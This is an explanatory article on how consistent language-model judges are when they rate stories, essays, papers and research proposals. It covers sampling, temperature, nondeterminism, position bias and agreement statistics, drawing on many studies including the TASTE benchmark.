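# How consistent language models are when they judge books, arguments and artworks

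## What it means for a model's verdict to be stable

A user gives a language model two short stories and asks which is better. The model picks the one about a lighthouse keeper and gives two paragraphs of reasons. The next day, the user starts a new conversation and asks the same question about the same stories, presented in the same order. This time the model picks the other story and gives reasons that read just as well.

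People ask models questions like this about essays, arguments, poems and paintings. Developers do so on a much larger scale with LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts or images. They use these judges to rank other models on public leaderboards and to help train them. When the task is arithmetic, the judge can be checked against the right answer. Creative writing has no checkable answer, as Nik Khah and Bahreini point out in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). This makes it hard to tell whether a verdict on a story is any good, though it is much easier to tell whether the verdict is stable.

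A verdict is a model's stated judgment of quality, given as a choice, a score or a sentence. It is stable to the extent that it stays the same when nothing relevant to the judgment has changed. A verdict must at least be stable for an assistant to present it as a considered opinion, meaning one it has reasons for and would give again.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. According to an explainer from the University of New Mexico, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then one is picked at random, weighted by those probabilities. This random choice is called sampling. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats both steps until the answer is complete.

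Nik Khah and Bahreini gave small open models two stories labelled A and B, followed by a sentence that stopped just before naming the more creative one. They then measured the probability of "A" and of "B" as the next token, without having the models write an answer. Suppose the probabilities are 70% for A and 30% for B. Those odds are the model's verdict, and any single answer is one draw from them. A user who asks once has a 30% chance of being told that B is better, and a user who asks twice gets two different answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Two matching answers are only weak evidence of a preference, since a model with no preference would give them half the time.

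Most assistants give reasons as well as a letter, and many current models work through the question at length before answering. The odds of each final choice then depend on everything the model has already written, so an early random draw, such as whether to praise the dialogue or complain about the ending, can affect the verdict. The tester can't read the overall odds from a single step and has to collect many complete answers and count the verdicts.

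Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the odds before each draw. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. With two tokens, this is the same as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Odds of 70 to 30 at temperature 1 become about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5, and about 60 to 40 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, so the lighthouse story wins every time, even though the model's preference for it is no stronger and the other story would still win 30% of the time at temperature 1.

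Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and to the way servers batch requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, which varies with traffic. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours, which is enough to swap two tokens that nearly tie. Real Python reports that Anthropic's programming interface rejects every temperature except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who tests those models cannot switch off the randomness and has to measure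 it instead.

The user's second conversation contained nothing from the first. A model works from the text in front of it, and it has no record of an earlier answer unless that text includes one. Software normally resends the whole conversation with every turn. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a trial feature, added in November, that stores the conversation on the server so that later requests can carry only the new messages, but the stored thread expires five minutes after its last use. Some assistants, however, carry saved notes between conversations, and a tester should turn that off. Repeated samples from new conversations are informative because the first answer cannot influence the second. Asking "are you sure?" within the same conversation is a different test, since the model then has both its earlier answer and a hint of the user's doubt.

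### Three reasons for a different answer

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) treats each verdict as one random trial whose inputs are the question, the two candidate texts, the wording of the request, and settings such as the choice of model, the temperature and the order of the texts. The lighthouse user changed none of these, so the different answer was due to chance. Differences between samples from exactly the same prompt are called run-to-run variation.

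Changing one of the inputs can also change the odds of each verdict. If that input has no bearing on quality, the change is a systematic bias. One example is position bias, a preference for whichever work comes first (or second). Another is a framing effect, in which a remark about the author or the user shifts the verdict even though the work stays the same.

A good judge should change its verdict when the user mentions something relevant, such as that the story is for six-year-olds or that the rival copies most of its plot from a published novel. A verdict is unstable only if it varies between runs or changes in response to something irrelevant.

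Asking a model the same question a hundred times averages out random variation and gives a good estimate of the odds of each verdict, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, the highest of any judge they measured for this. It also had the worst position bias of all 21, with its choices 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Someone who only repeated the question would have rated it the steadiest judge. The remedy is to vary conditions that should not matter, such as order and wording, and average over them. A model's lean is the share of samples that favour one work, averaged in this way.

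Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for researchers who classify texts by hand, infers reliability from agreement between people working under "various circumstances that should not impact the generated data". Deciding which circumstances should not matter takes some judgment. An author's name, for example, has no bearing on whether a sentence is well made, but it may well bear on whether a memoir is believable.

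It is also hard to reword a case without changing something relevant to the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether altered versions of a moral case change a model's verdict. Two raters checked 100 of the altered versions, and both found the central conflict intact in every one. But one rater saw unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and the reported figures imply that they flagged only one version in common. If a rewrite has changed something that matters, a new verdict may be the right response, and counting it as instability wrongly attributes the tester's error to the model.

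### Stability, accuracy and agreement with others

A perfectly steady judge can be steadily wrong. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked their judges by pairing stories with scrambled copies of themselves, the same words in random order. Asked which was more creative, one judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. That is a firm verdict, and no theory of taste is needed to see that it is a bad one. (Asked which was better, the same judge passed the check.)

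Krippendorff distinguishes three properties. Stability is whether one coder classifies documents the same way when they see them again. Replicability is whether different coders with the same instructions classify them the same way. Accuracy is whether the results match a trusted standard. Stories and paintings have no such standard, so researchers usually use agreement with human readers as a substitute, although readers disagree among themselves.

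A model's verdicts can be stable and still often differ from a human's, so agreement can't be inferred from stability. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model judge compared 30 pairs of texts for creative quality. It kept its verdict in 83.3% of cases when the order of the texts was reversed, but it matched the human reviewer in 40%. The sample is small, and because each pair had only one reviewer, some of the disagreement may come from reviewers with unusual judgments.

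Agreement between models is separate from the stability of any one model, so comparing a single verdict from Claude with one from GPT can show how the two differ but not whether either is stable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where the judges scored other models' answers for signs of misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores across three runs in 94% of cases. Agreement between the two judge models was much weaker, at 0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For *SAGE* (2026), a method of scoring literary quality, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet both scored 30 stories. Their scores correlated fairly closely (0.775), but Claude's were about half a point lower, which shows that two models can rank stories in much the same order while using the scale differently.

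The properties partly depend on each other, however. A judge that often contradicts itself cannot match anyone else consistently. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ask what an 80% match with human judges means when the model has low agreement with itself.

### Measuring agreement

Testers collect verdicts in two main forms. In a pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two works, and the natural summary is how often it picks each one across repeated samples. In scoring, the model rates each work alone, say from 1 to 10, and the natural summary is the average of the scores and their spread. Scores can show that two works are about equal, whereas a pairwise comparison usually forces the model to pick a winner.

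The simplest measure of consistency across a set of works is percentage agreement, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, define as the proportion of items on which two observers give matching descriptions. When the measure is used for a model's agreement with itself, the two observers are two runs of the model. Hayes and Krippendorff call the measure "flawed in nearly all important respects", mainly because some matches happen by chance and the percentage doesn't show how many. If a model picked at random between two equally likely verdicts, two runs would match half the time, and with three verdicts they would match a third of the time.

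Chance agreement is much higher when a judge gives one answer most of the time. In a two-label example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, a judge says "good" 95% of the time. If its answers had nothing to do with the works, two runs would both say "good" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them and both say "bad" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for a total of 90.5% agreement by chance. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly worse than chance.

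Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the judge that nearly always says "good", observed disagreement is 10% and expected disagreement is 9.5%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. If the judge had split its answers evenly between "good" and "bad", expected disagreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of 0.80. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

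With few items, the calculation needs a small adjustment. Krippendorff illustrates it with two people, Meg and Owen, who each answer yes or no about ten items. They match on six, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 answers include 14 of one kind and 6 of the other, and two answers drawn from that pool without replacement differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 0.095, which means that their 60 per cent agreement is only slightly better than chance.

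For scores, Krippendorff's alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7 followed by an 8 counts as 1 and a 7 followed by a 10 counts as 9. The choice of weighting matters when comparing published figures. One of Krippendorff's example datasets gives an alpha of 0.743 when its values are treated as labels and 0.849 when they are treated as numbers on a scale.

The correction makes a large difference. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha for two raters. Every judge's raw agreement exceeded its corrected figure by at least 33 percentage points. A judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

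Alpha can mislead too if the works in the test are very similar. The raters in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also checked whether each altered case changed the feature it was meant to change. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time, but alpha was −0.01. Even careful raters could get this result, because almost every case passed and they had little chance to show that they could tell a pass from a failure. It makes sense to report percentage agreement and alpha together, along with how often each answer occurred.

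A very varied set of works has the opposite effect. In *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, GPT-5.4 scored 20 stories three times each. The stories were chosen to span the full range of quality, and only 2.6% of the variation in scores came from re-running the judge. That is an excellent result, but a story's three scores still typically scattered by about 8 points on a scale from −180 to 105. This matters little when comparing a fine story with a terrible one, but it can reverse the ranking of two stories five points apart. Figures like these depend on the works as well as the judge, so a judge that is stable on varied material may still be inconsistent when ranking two stories of similar merit.

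Alpha compares disagreement within works to the variation across many works, so it can't help the user with the lighthouse story, who has only one pair. The useful figure for a single pair is the lean, and two answers are far too few to estimate it.

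## Asking the same question again

To estimate how often a model prefers each story, a tester asks the same question many times and counts the verdicts. Every sample uses the same prompt, with the stories in the same order, and starts in a new conversation. The settings, such as temperature and the amount of reasoning, should be the ones that users get, because lowering the temperature to make the verdicts more uniform would mean testing a setup that nobody will use.

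For each sample, the tester should save the full answer, the verdict, the settings, the date and the exact model version. Verdicts can change a great deal between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus review the same 183 conference submissions, and the share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points. Anyone who pools samples from before and after an update like that will mistake the change for run-to-run variation.

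Researchers should also record failed answers, because leaving them out makes a judge look steadier than it is if hard cases produce more of them. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had no readable verdict because they hit the length limit first. Ayyagari saw no sign that hard cases produced more of these failures, and nearly eliminated them by making the software return the verdict in a fixed field.

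The tester also has to make sure that each answer is newly generated. If a service stores its answer and returns it whenever the same prompt comes in, a hundred samples amount to one. Ayyagari suggests adding a different short, meaningless string to the prompt each time. The prompts then differ slightly, so it makes sense to compare a batch run with the strings to one run without them.

### How many samples to take

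If a model picks story A 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, two samples disagree 42% of the time, and five samples all agree only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). A majority vote is more consistent than a single sample. The majority of five samples picks A about 84% of the time, which is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them pick A (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168). With 21 samples, the majority picks A 97% of the time.

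If a model picks A 70% of the time, two testers who each take the majority of five answers will still announce different winners 27% of the time. Voting helps least with close calls, where testers most need help. If the model picks A 55% of the time, a majority of five picks it 59% of the time, and a majority of 21 picks it only 68% of the time.

A majority vote also hides the margin, since 3–2 and 5–0 both come out as "A". It is better to report the share of samples that chose A, along with its standard error. For a true share p and n samples, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the true share is 70%, that is about 14 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

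Even if a model picks the same story ten times in a row, it might still pick the other one a quarter of the time. A model that picks story A 74% of the time will pick it in all ten runs about once in every 20 sets of ten.

For a single pair of works, 20 samples is a reasonable minimum. That is enough to distinguish a strong preference (90 to 10) from no preference, but not enough to distinguish a mild one (60 to 40) from no preference. A tester with hundreds of pairs can take far fewer samples of each, because the errors average out across pairs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten and settled on three, since the extra runs hardly changed their measure of agreement. More runs give a more precise estimate of a judge's consistency, but they don't make its individual verdicts more consistent.

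### Seven sessions with ten stories

Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, had six models score the same ten science fiction stories from 0 to 100 in seven separate sessions, all on one day in May 2025. Otsuka prompted the models to act as literary critics and to consider structure, originality, emotional effect and overall quality. The stories were new and unpublished, so the models' training data could not have included opinions about them.

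Otsuka measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha estimates how closely the average of the seven sessions would correlate with the average of another seven. A user who asks once gets a single session, which is much less reliable than the average of seven.

To work out how much less, treat each score as the model's long-run average for that story plus random noise. Let r be the share of the variation that comes from the long-run averages, which is also the correlation to expect between two single sessions. Averaging k sessions leaves the long-run averages alone and divides the variance of the noise by k, so:

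alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for r gives the reliability of one session:

r = alpha ÷ (k − (k − 1) × alpha)

For Claude Sonnet 4, alpha was 0.89, so r is 0.89 ÷ (7 − 6 × 0.89), or about 0.54. The table shows the same conversion for all six models. Its last column gives the average correlation that Otsuka found between rankings from different sessions.

| Model | Alpha for seven sessions pooled | Converted to one session | Measured rank correlation between sessions |
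|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The converted figures are close to the measured ones and well below the alphas. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that two sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 rank about a third of all pairs of stories in opposite orders. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share is nearly half, about what random rankings would give.

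The instructions may have caused some of this. Otsuka banned ties and required a gap of at least ten points between the best and worst story. A model with no preference between two stories still had to rank one higher, and it could rank the other higher the next time.

The stories were probably hard to separate as well. Otsuka's stories were written with help from ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated all ten from Japanese into English, which may have given them a similar style. Their average scores ran only from 80.0 to 87.8. The same models would probably have earned higher alphas on a more varied set. (Otsuka kept both of the helper models off the panel of judges, though ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 come from the same two families.)

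NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents, gave each story the same score in all seven sessions. Otsuka suggests that it evaluates deterministically, but also lists stored answers among the platform effects that could have influenced the results. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the browser version doesn't show the temperature setting. If the service returned stored answers, the model judged each story only once, and the identical scores are no evidence of its consistency.

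Gemini was the least consistent of the six models, even though its settings included a fixed seed, a starting number meant to make the random draws come out the same each time.

### Three judges on three tasks

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 32B. They ran each model three times at temperature 0.6 on three tasks. In SummaC, the model labels a summary as factually consistent or inconsistent with the original article. In SummEval, it rates summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie.

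On SummaC, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judgment is more a matter of taste, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the same models. These figures measure agreement between single runs, so they are best compared with Otsuka's converted figures rather than the pooled ones.

Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. In every other case, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs picked at random would disagree on at least about 26% of cases.

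On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent when rating coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had very low alphas on fluency. This may be partly because most of the summaries were fluent, which lowers alpha.

SummaC comes with human labels, so Haldar and Hockenmaier could also check whether repeating the question made the judges agree more with people. They compared the average single run, a majority vote over three runs, and a run without sampling (temperature 0). The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

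| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | Without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote did better every time, by between one and three points. If a judge gives the right label for a summary 70% of the time, a majority of three gets it right 78% of the time. But if the judge is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers that to 22%. So voting helps overall when the judge is usually right on most of the summaries it labels inconsistently, as these judges evidently were. For a story with no agreed answer, a vote only shows more clearly which judgment the model tends to give.

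A run without sampling can do worse than a majority vote because the most likely line of reasoning does not always lead to the most likely verdict. Suppose that, with sampling, a model starts with the dialogue 40% of the time, the plot 30% and the ending 30%. Starting with the dialogue leads it to prefer story A, while starting with either of the others leads it to prefer story B. Without sampling, it always starts with the dialogue and picks A. With sampling, it picks B 60% of the time, so a majority vote will usually pick B.

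This could explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which reason before they answer. It fits Llama 3.1 less well, because the prompt asked for a single number. Llama's accuracy also varied by about two points from run to run, so its gap may be partly due to chance.

### Results from newer models

Models from 2026 look steadier when they score essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each at temperature 0.7. Re-running the judge accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in scores. Nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But the essays varied widely in quality, which raises reliability. The scores for a single essay still typically varied by about 43 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

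Results for peer review are more mixed. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), each model reviewed ten papers ten times. Ratings of the same paper typically varied by about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the two most consistent of six reviewers changed their ratings in 5% and 6% of second reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a median variation of 0.7 points for a system that reviews a manuscript and then audits its own review, but the test covered only ten papers, each graded three times.

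Averages over many papers can hide changes in the scores of individual papers. In *Review Arcade* (2026), four open models reviewed papers three times at temperature 1. Their overall match with human reviewers hardly changed between runs, but 40.5% of papers got a different score in at least one run, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models graded each finished project three times. All three scores matched for only 12% of projects, and the highest and lowest differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. When models revised their projects for a third round, 51% of the changes in score were within the grader's own noise. If a writer revises a story and its score rises by a couple of points, the rise may only reflect variation in the model's grading.

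There is less evidence on fiction. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked passages in AI-generated stories from five African communities and sorted them into categories. Across three identical runs, category agreement was 0.91 for the stories in Kikuyu but 0.76 for those in Xichangana, so a model that judges consistently in one language may be less consistent in another.

Scores may also vary more when the text is longer. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), closed models' scores for whole novels varied so much from run to run that the researchers averaged five runs. They suspect that a very long text gives the model more chances to focus on minor or uncertain details, and they note that the problem is milder with short stories.

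### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Those novel scores varied even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0. A rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and they kept diverging after that. When the engineers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

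SGLang, another program for running models, now has a similar option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test in which 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The fix slows the model down. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix. Testers who run a model on their own machines can accept the slower speed, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to offer the option.

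It is harmless if a model words Feynman's birthplace differently from one run to the next, but when a judge writes out its reasons, a change in wording can lead to a different verdict. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on standard sets of chatbot answers. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts in one of these sets, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari took no steps to stop the service from returning stored answers. It can't have done so every time, since some verdicts changed, but if it sometimes did, the true rates of disagreement are higher.

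Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found that outcomes changed much more often. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics requests at temperature 0, and an unchanged rerun altered the outcome (a win for either side, or a tie) on 21.2% of them. One likely reason is that Yorke chose two evenly matched models, so many of the comparisons were close. Where the judge had scored the two answers as level, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% where it had scored one clearly higher. The figure for close calls is the relevant one for a user comparing two good stories.

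The total score in Yorke's test moved by only about a point, because the changes largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict shifted towards one model on 56 requests and towards the other on 49. A judge like this can be used to tell which model is better overall, but its verdict on any one pair of answers is much less reliable.

### Why a repeated answer can still be arbitrary

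If a tester sets the temperature to 0 and removes any remaining variation, the model will give the same single-letter answer 100 times out of 100, whether the odds favor that answer by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. The repeats therefore don't show how strong the preference is.

The verdict may also depend on whether the model is asked to give reasons. Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict with no reasoning, using shorter instructions. These bare verdicts were far more repeatable, with the same outcome on 93% to 98% of requests when rerun, but they differed from the reasoned verdicts on roughly 40% of requests. Most of the differences came from calling more ties, and in the simplest version only 4% were outright reversals of the winner. Rerunning the short version alone would not have revealed these differences. Yorke had no correct answers to show which set of verdicts was better. The two steadiest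 reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* also gave only a rating, so their low rates of change may not hold for reviewers that explain themselves.

Repetition can't correct a consistent error either. In Sunkavalli's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only one run to reach a reliability of 0.80, but on a 1,000-point scale it scored the essays an average of 189 points lower than the human markers did.

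## Reversing the order of two works

Suppose the tester always puts the lighthouse story first, and the model picks it in 18 of 20 samples. The model may prefer that story, or it may favour whichever story comes first. To find out, the tester does an order swap, asking the same question with the two stories in the opposite order.

Prompts usually label whichever work comes first A and the other B. Reversing the order therefore swaps the labels, so a model that answers "A" both times has picked a different work each time. The tester should convert each letter back to a title before counting the answers.

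### Separating preference from position

Suppose the model picks the lighthouse story 90% of the time when the story comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average, 70%, is the model's preference for the story. Half the difference, 20 percentage points, is the effect of position, which is added to the average when the story comes first and subtracted when it comes second.

Showing two works in only one order isn't enough to separate a model's preference between them from the effect of their position. If the model picks the first work 90% of the time, its underlying preference for that work could be 70% with position adding 20 points, 90% with position adding nothing, or 50% with position adding 40 points.

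A tester can test both orders without taking extra samples, by taking ten in each order instead of 20 in one. In this example, the lean and the push would then each have a standard error of about 9 points, or about 4 points with 50 samples in each order.

Some prompts ask how much better one work is. The tester can score the answers from +2 (the first work is much better) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (the second is much better). These scores describe positions and not stories, so the arithmetic is different. When the stories trade places, a real preference changes sign and a position bias does not. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, use this to separate the two:

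preference = (verdict in the original order − verdict in the reversed order) ÷ 2

position bias = (verdict in the original order + verdict in the reversed order) ÷ 2

If the lighthouse story gets +2 when it comes first and ties when the order is reversed, the preference for it and the position bias are both 1. If the verdict is +1 in both orders, the preference is 0 and the bias is 1, so the model slightly favours whatever comes first. If the verdict is +1 in the first order and −1 in the reversed order, the preference is 1 and the bias is 0.

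The method treats every step on the scale as equal, and it can give wrong results near the ends. A preference of 2 and a bias of 1 should give a verdict of +3 in the original order, but the scale stops at +2. The reversed order gives −1, so the formulas return a preference of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5.

Percentages are also capped at 100, so a story with a 90% share cannot gain another 20 points. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using odds. In the lighthouse example, the odds are 9 to 1 when the story comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. If coming first multiplies the odds by some number and coming second divides them by the same number, that number must be 3 and the underlying preference must be 3 to 1 (3 × 3 = 9 and 3 ÷ 3 = 1). Without a position effect, the model would then pick the lighthouse story 75% of the time, slightly more than the 70% lean.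 The lean is simpler and assumes less about how position works, so it is the better figure to report for a single pair.

Gondara and colleagues applied their split to three judges. Each judge compared 500 chatbot answers with a reference answer to the same request, in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each had a position bias of −0.33, towards the second answer. Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia, had a bias of +0.89, towards the first. To see whether the remaining preferences reflected quality, the researchers compared them with scores that GPT-4 had given the same answers. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen, but only 0.10 for Nemotron, whose verdicts depended mostly on position.

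A quicker check is to show the judge the same text twice, since any verdict except a tie must then come from position. Nemotron called a tie only 42.3% of the time, DeepSeek 95.8% and Qwen 99.6%. But Qwen still had a clear bias when the two answers differed. It presumably passed the check by detecting that the texts were identical and calling a tie, so passing is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

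### Allowing for chance

A model that changes its verdict after a swap might have changed it without the swap. In the lighthouse example, a tester who takes one sample in each order gets different winners 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). But two samples in the same order also disagree 18% of the time when the lighthouse story is first and 50% of the time when it is second. These average 34%, so position accounts for the remaining 16 points of the 50%.

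That excess always equals the square of the gap between the two shares (0.4² = 0.16), so a small bias adds few reversals. If the shares were 75% and 65%, a swap would produce only one more disagreement per hundred than a plain repeat.

The direction of the reversals is more informative. In the lighthouse example, the model picks the first story in both orders 45% of the time and the second story in both orders 5% of the time. Without a position bias, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. A tester should therefore run plain repeats as a baseline and record which position each reversal favours.

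### Order and chance in TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. These judgments have no answer key, so the task is closer to comparing essays than to marking arithmetic. The benchmark measures models' consistency both when the order of two proposals is swapped and when the same comparison is repeated unchanged.

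The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The team then discarded the weaker questions and had Opus 4.6 write 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them answering each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. In 17% of disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal,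 so some of the early disagreement was not about taste.

The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the correct answer. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. This leaves 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same question.

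To estimate how well a human would do, the team used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who set the answer. For each proposal in a pair, they drew one of these scores at random, then checked whether the "correct" proposal had the higher score. Leaving out ties, it did 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues think this figure is slightly too low, because the two scores could come from different people, one more generous than the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

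The team then tested 19 models at their highest reasoning settings. Each model gave the probability that one proposal was better, and the team averaged its accuracy over both orders and over prompts with and without the original question. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so most of them could be the result of guessing.

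When shown the question, Fable 5 scored 31% on the 18 pairs that share a question and 69% on the other 74. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but their written reasons suggest that they focused on this anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points, although the sample is small.

To test consistency, the team measured how much each model's probabilities changed when the proposals were in reverse order, and how much they changed when the model answered the same prompt again. The table gives the average size of the change in percentage points for eight of the models.

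| Model | Order reversed | Same order repeated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 8 | 59% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 16 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 12 | 9 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 | 8 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 19 | 41% |

Swapping the order also draws a new sample, so the first two columns would match if position had no effect. They do match for Fable 5 and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6-luna's judgments move about twice as far after a swap as after a repeat, and Opus 4.6's move about three times as far.

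Subtracting one column from the other understates the effect of position, because random changes sometimes cancel it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average change rises by only 5 points, from 19 to 24, but position would have to shift every pair by more than 15 points to cause that rise. This estimate assumes that the shift is the same for every pair and that the random changes roughly follow a bell curve.

Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. This is a little surprising, because the accuracy figures average over both orders, so a simple bias towards one position should mostly cancel out. Perhaps a model that relies heavily on position makes less use of what the proposals say. The evidence is weak, though, because with 19 models a correlation of this size only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the accuracy scores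 are imprecise. Opus 5 is also a clear exception. It was one of the models least sensitive to order, but it did no better than guessing.

### Image judges

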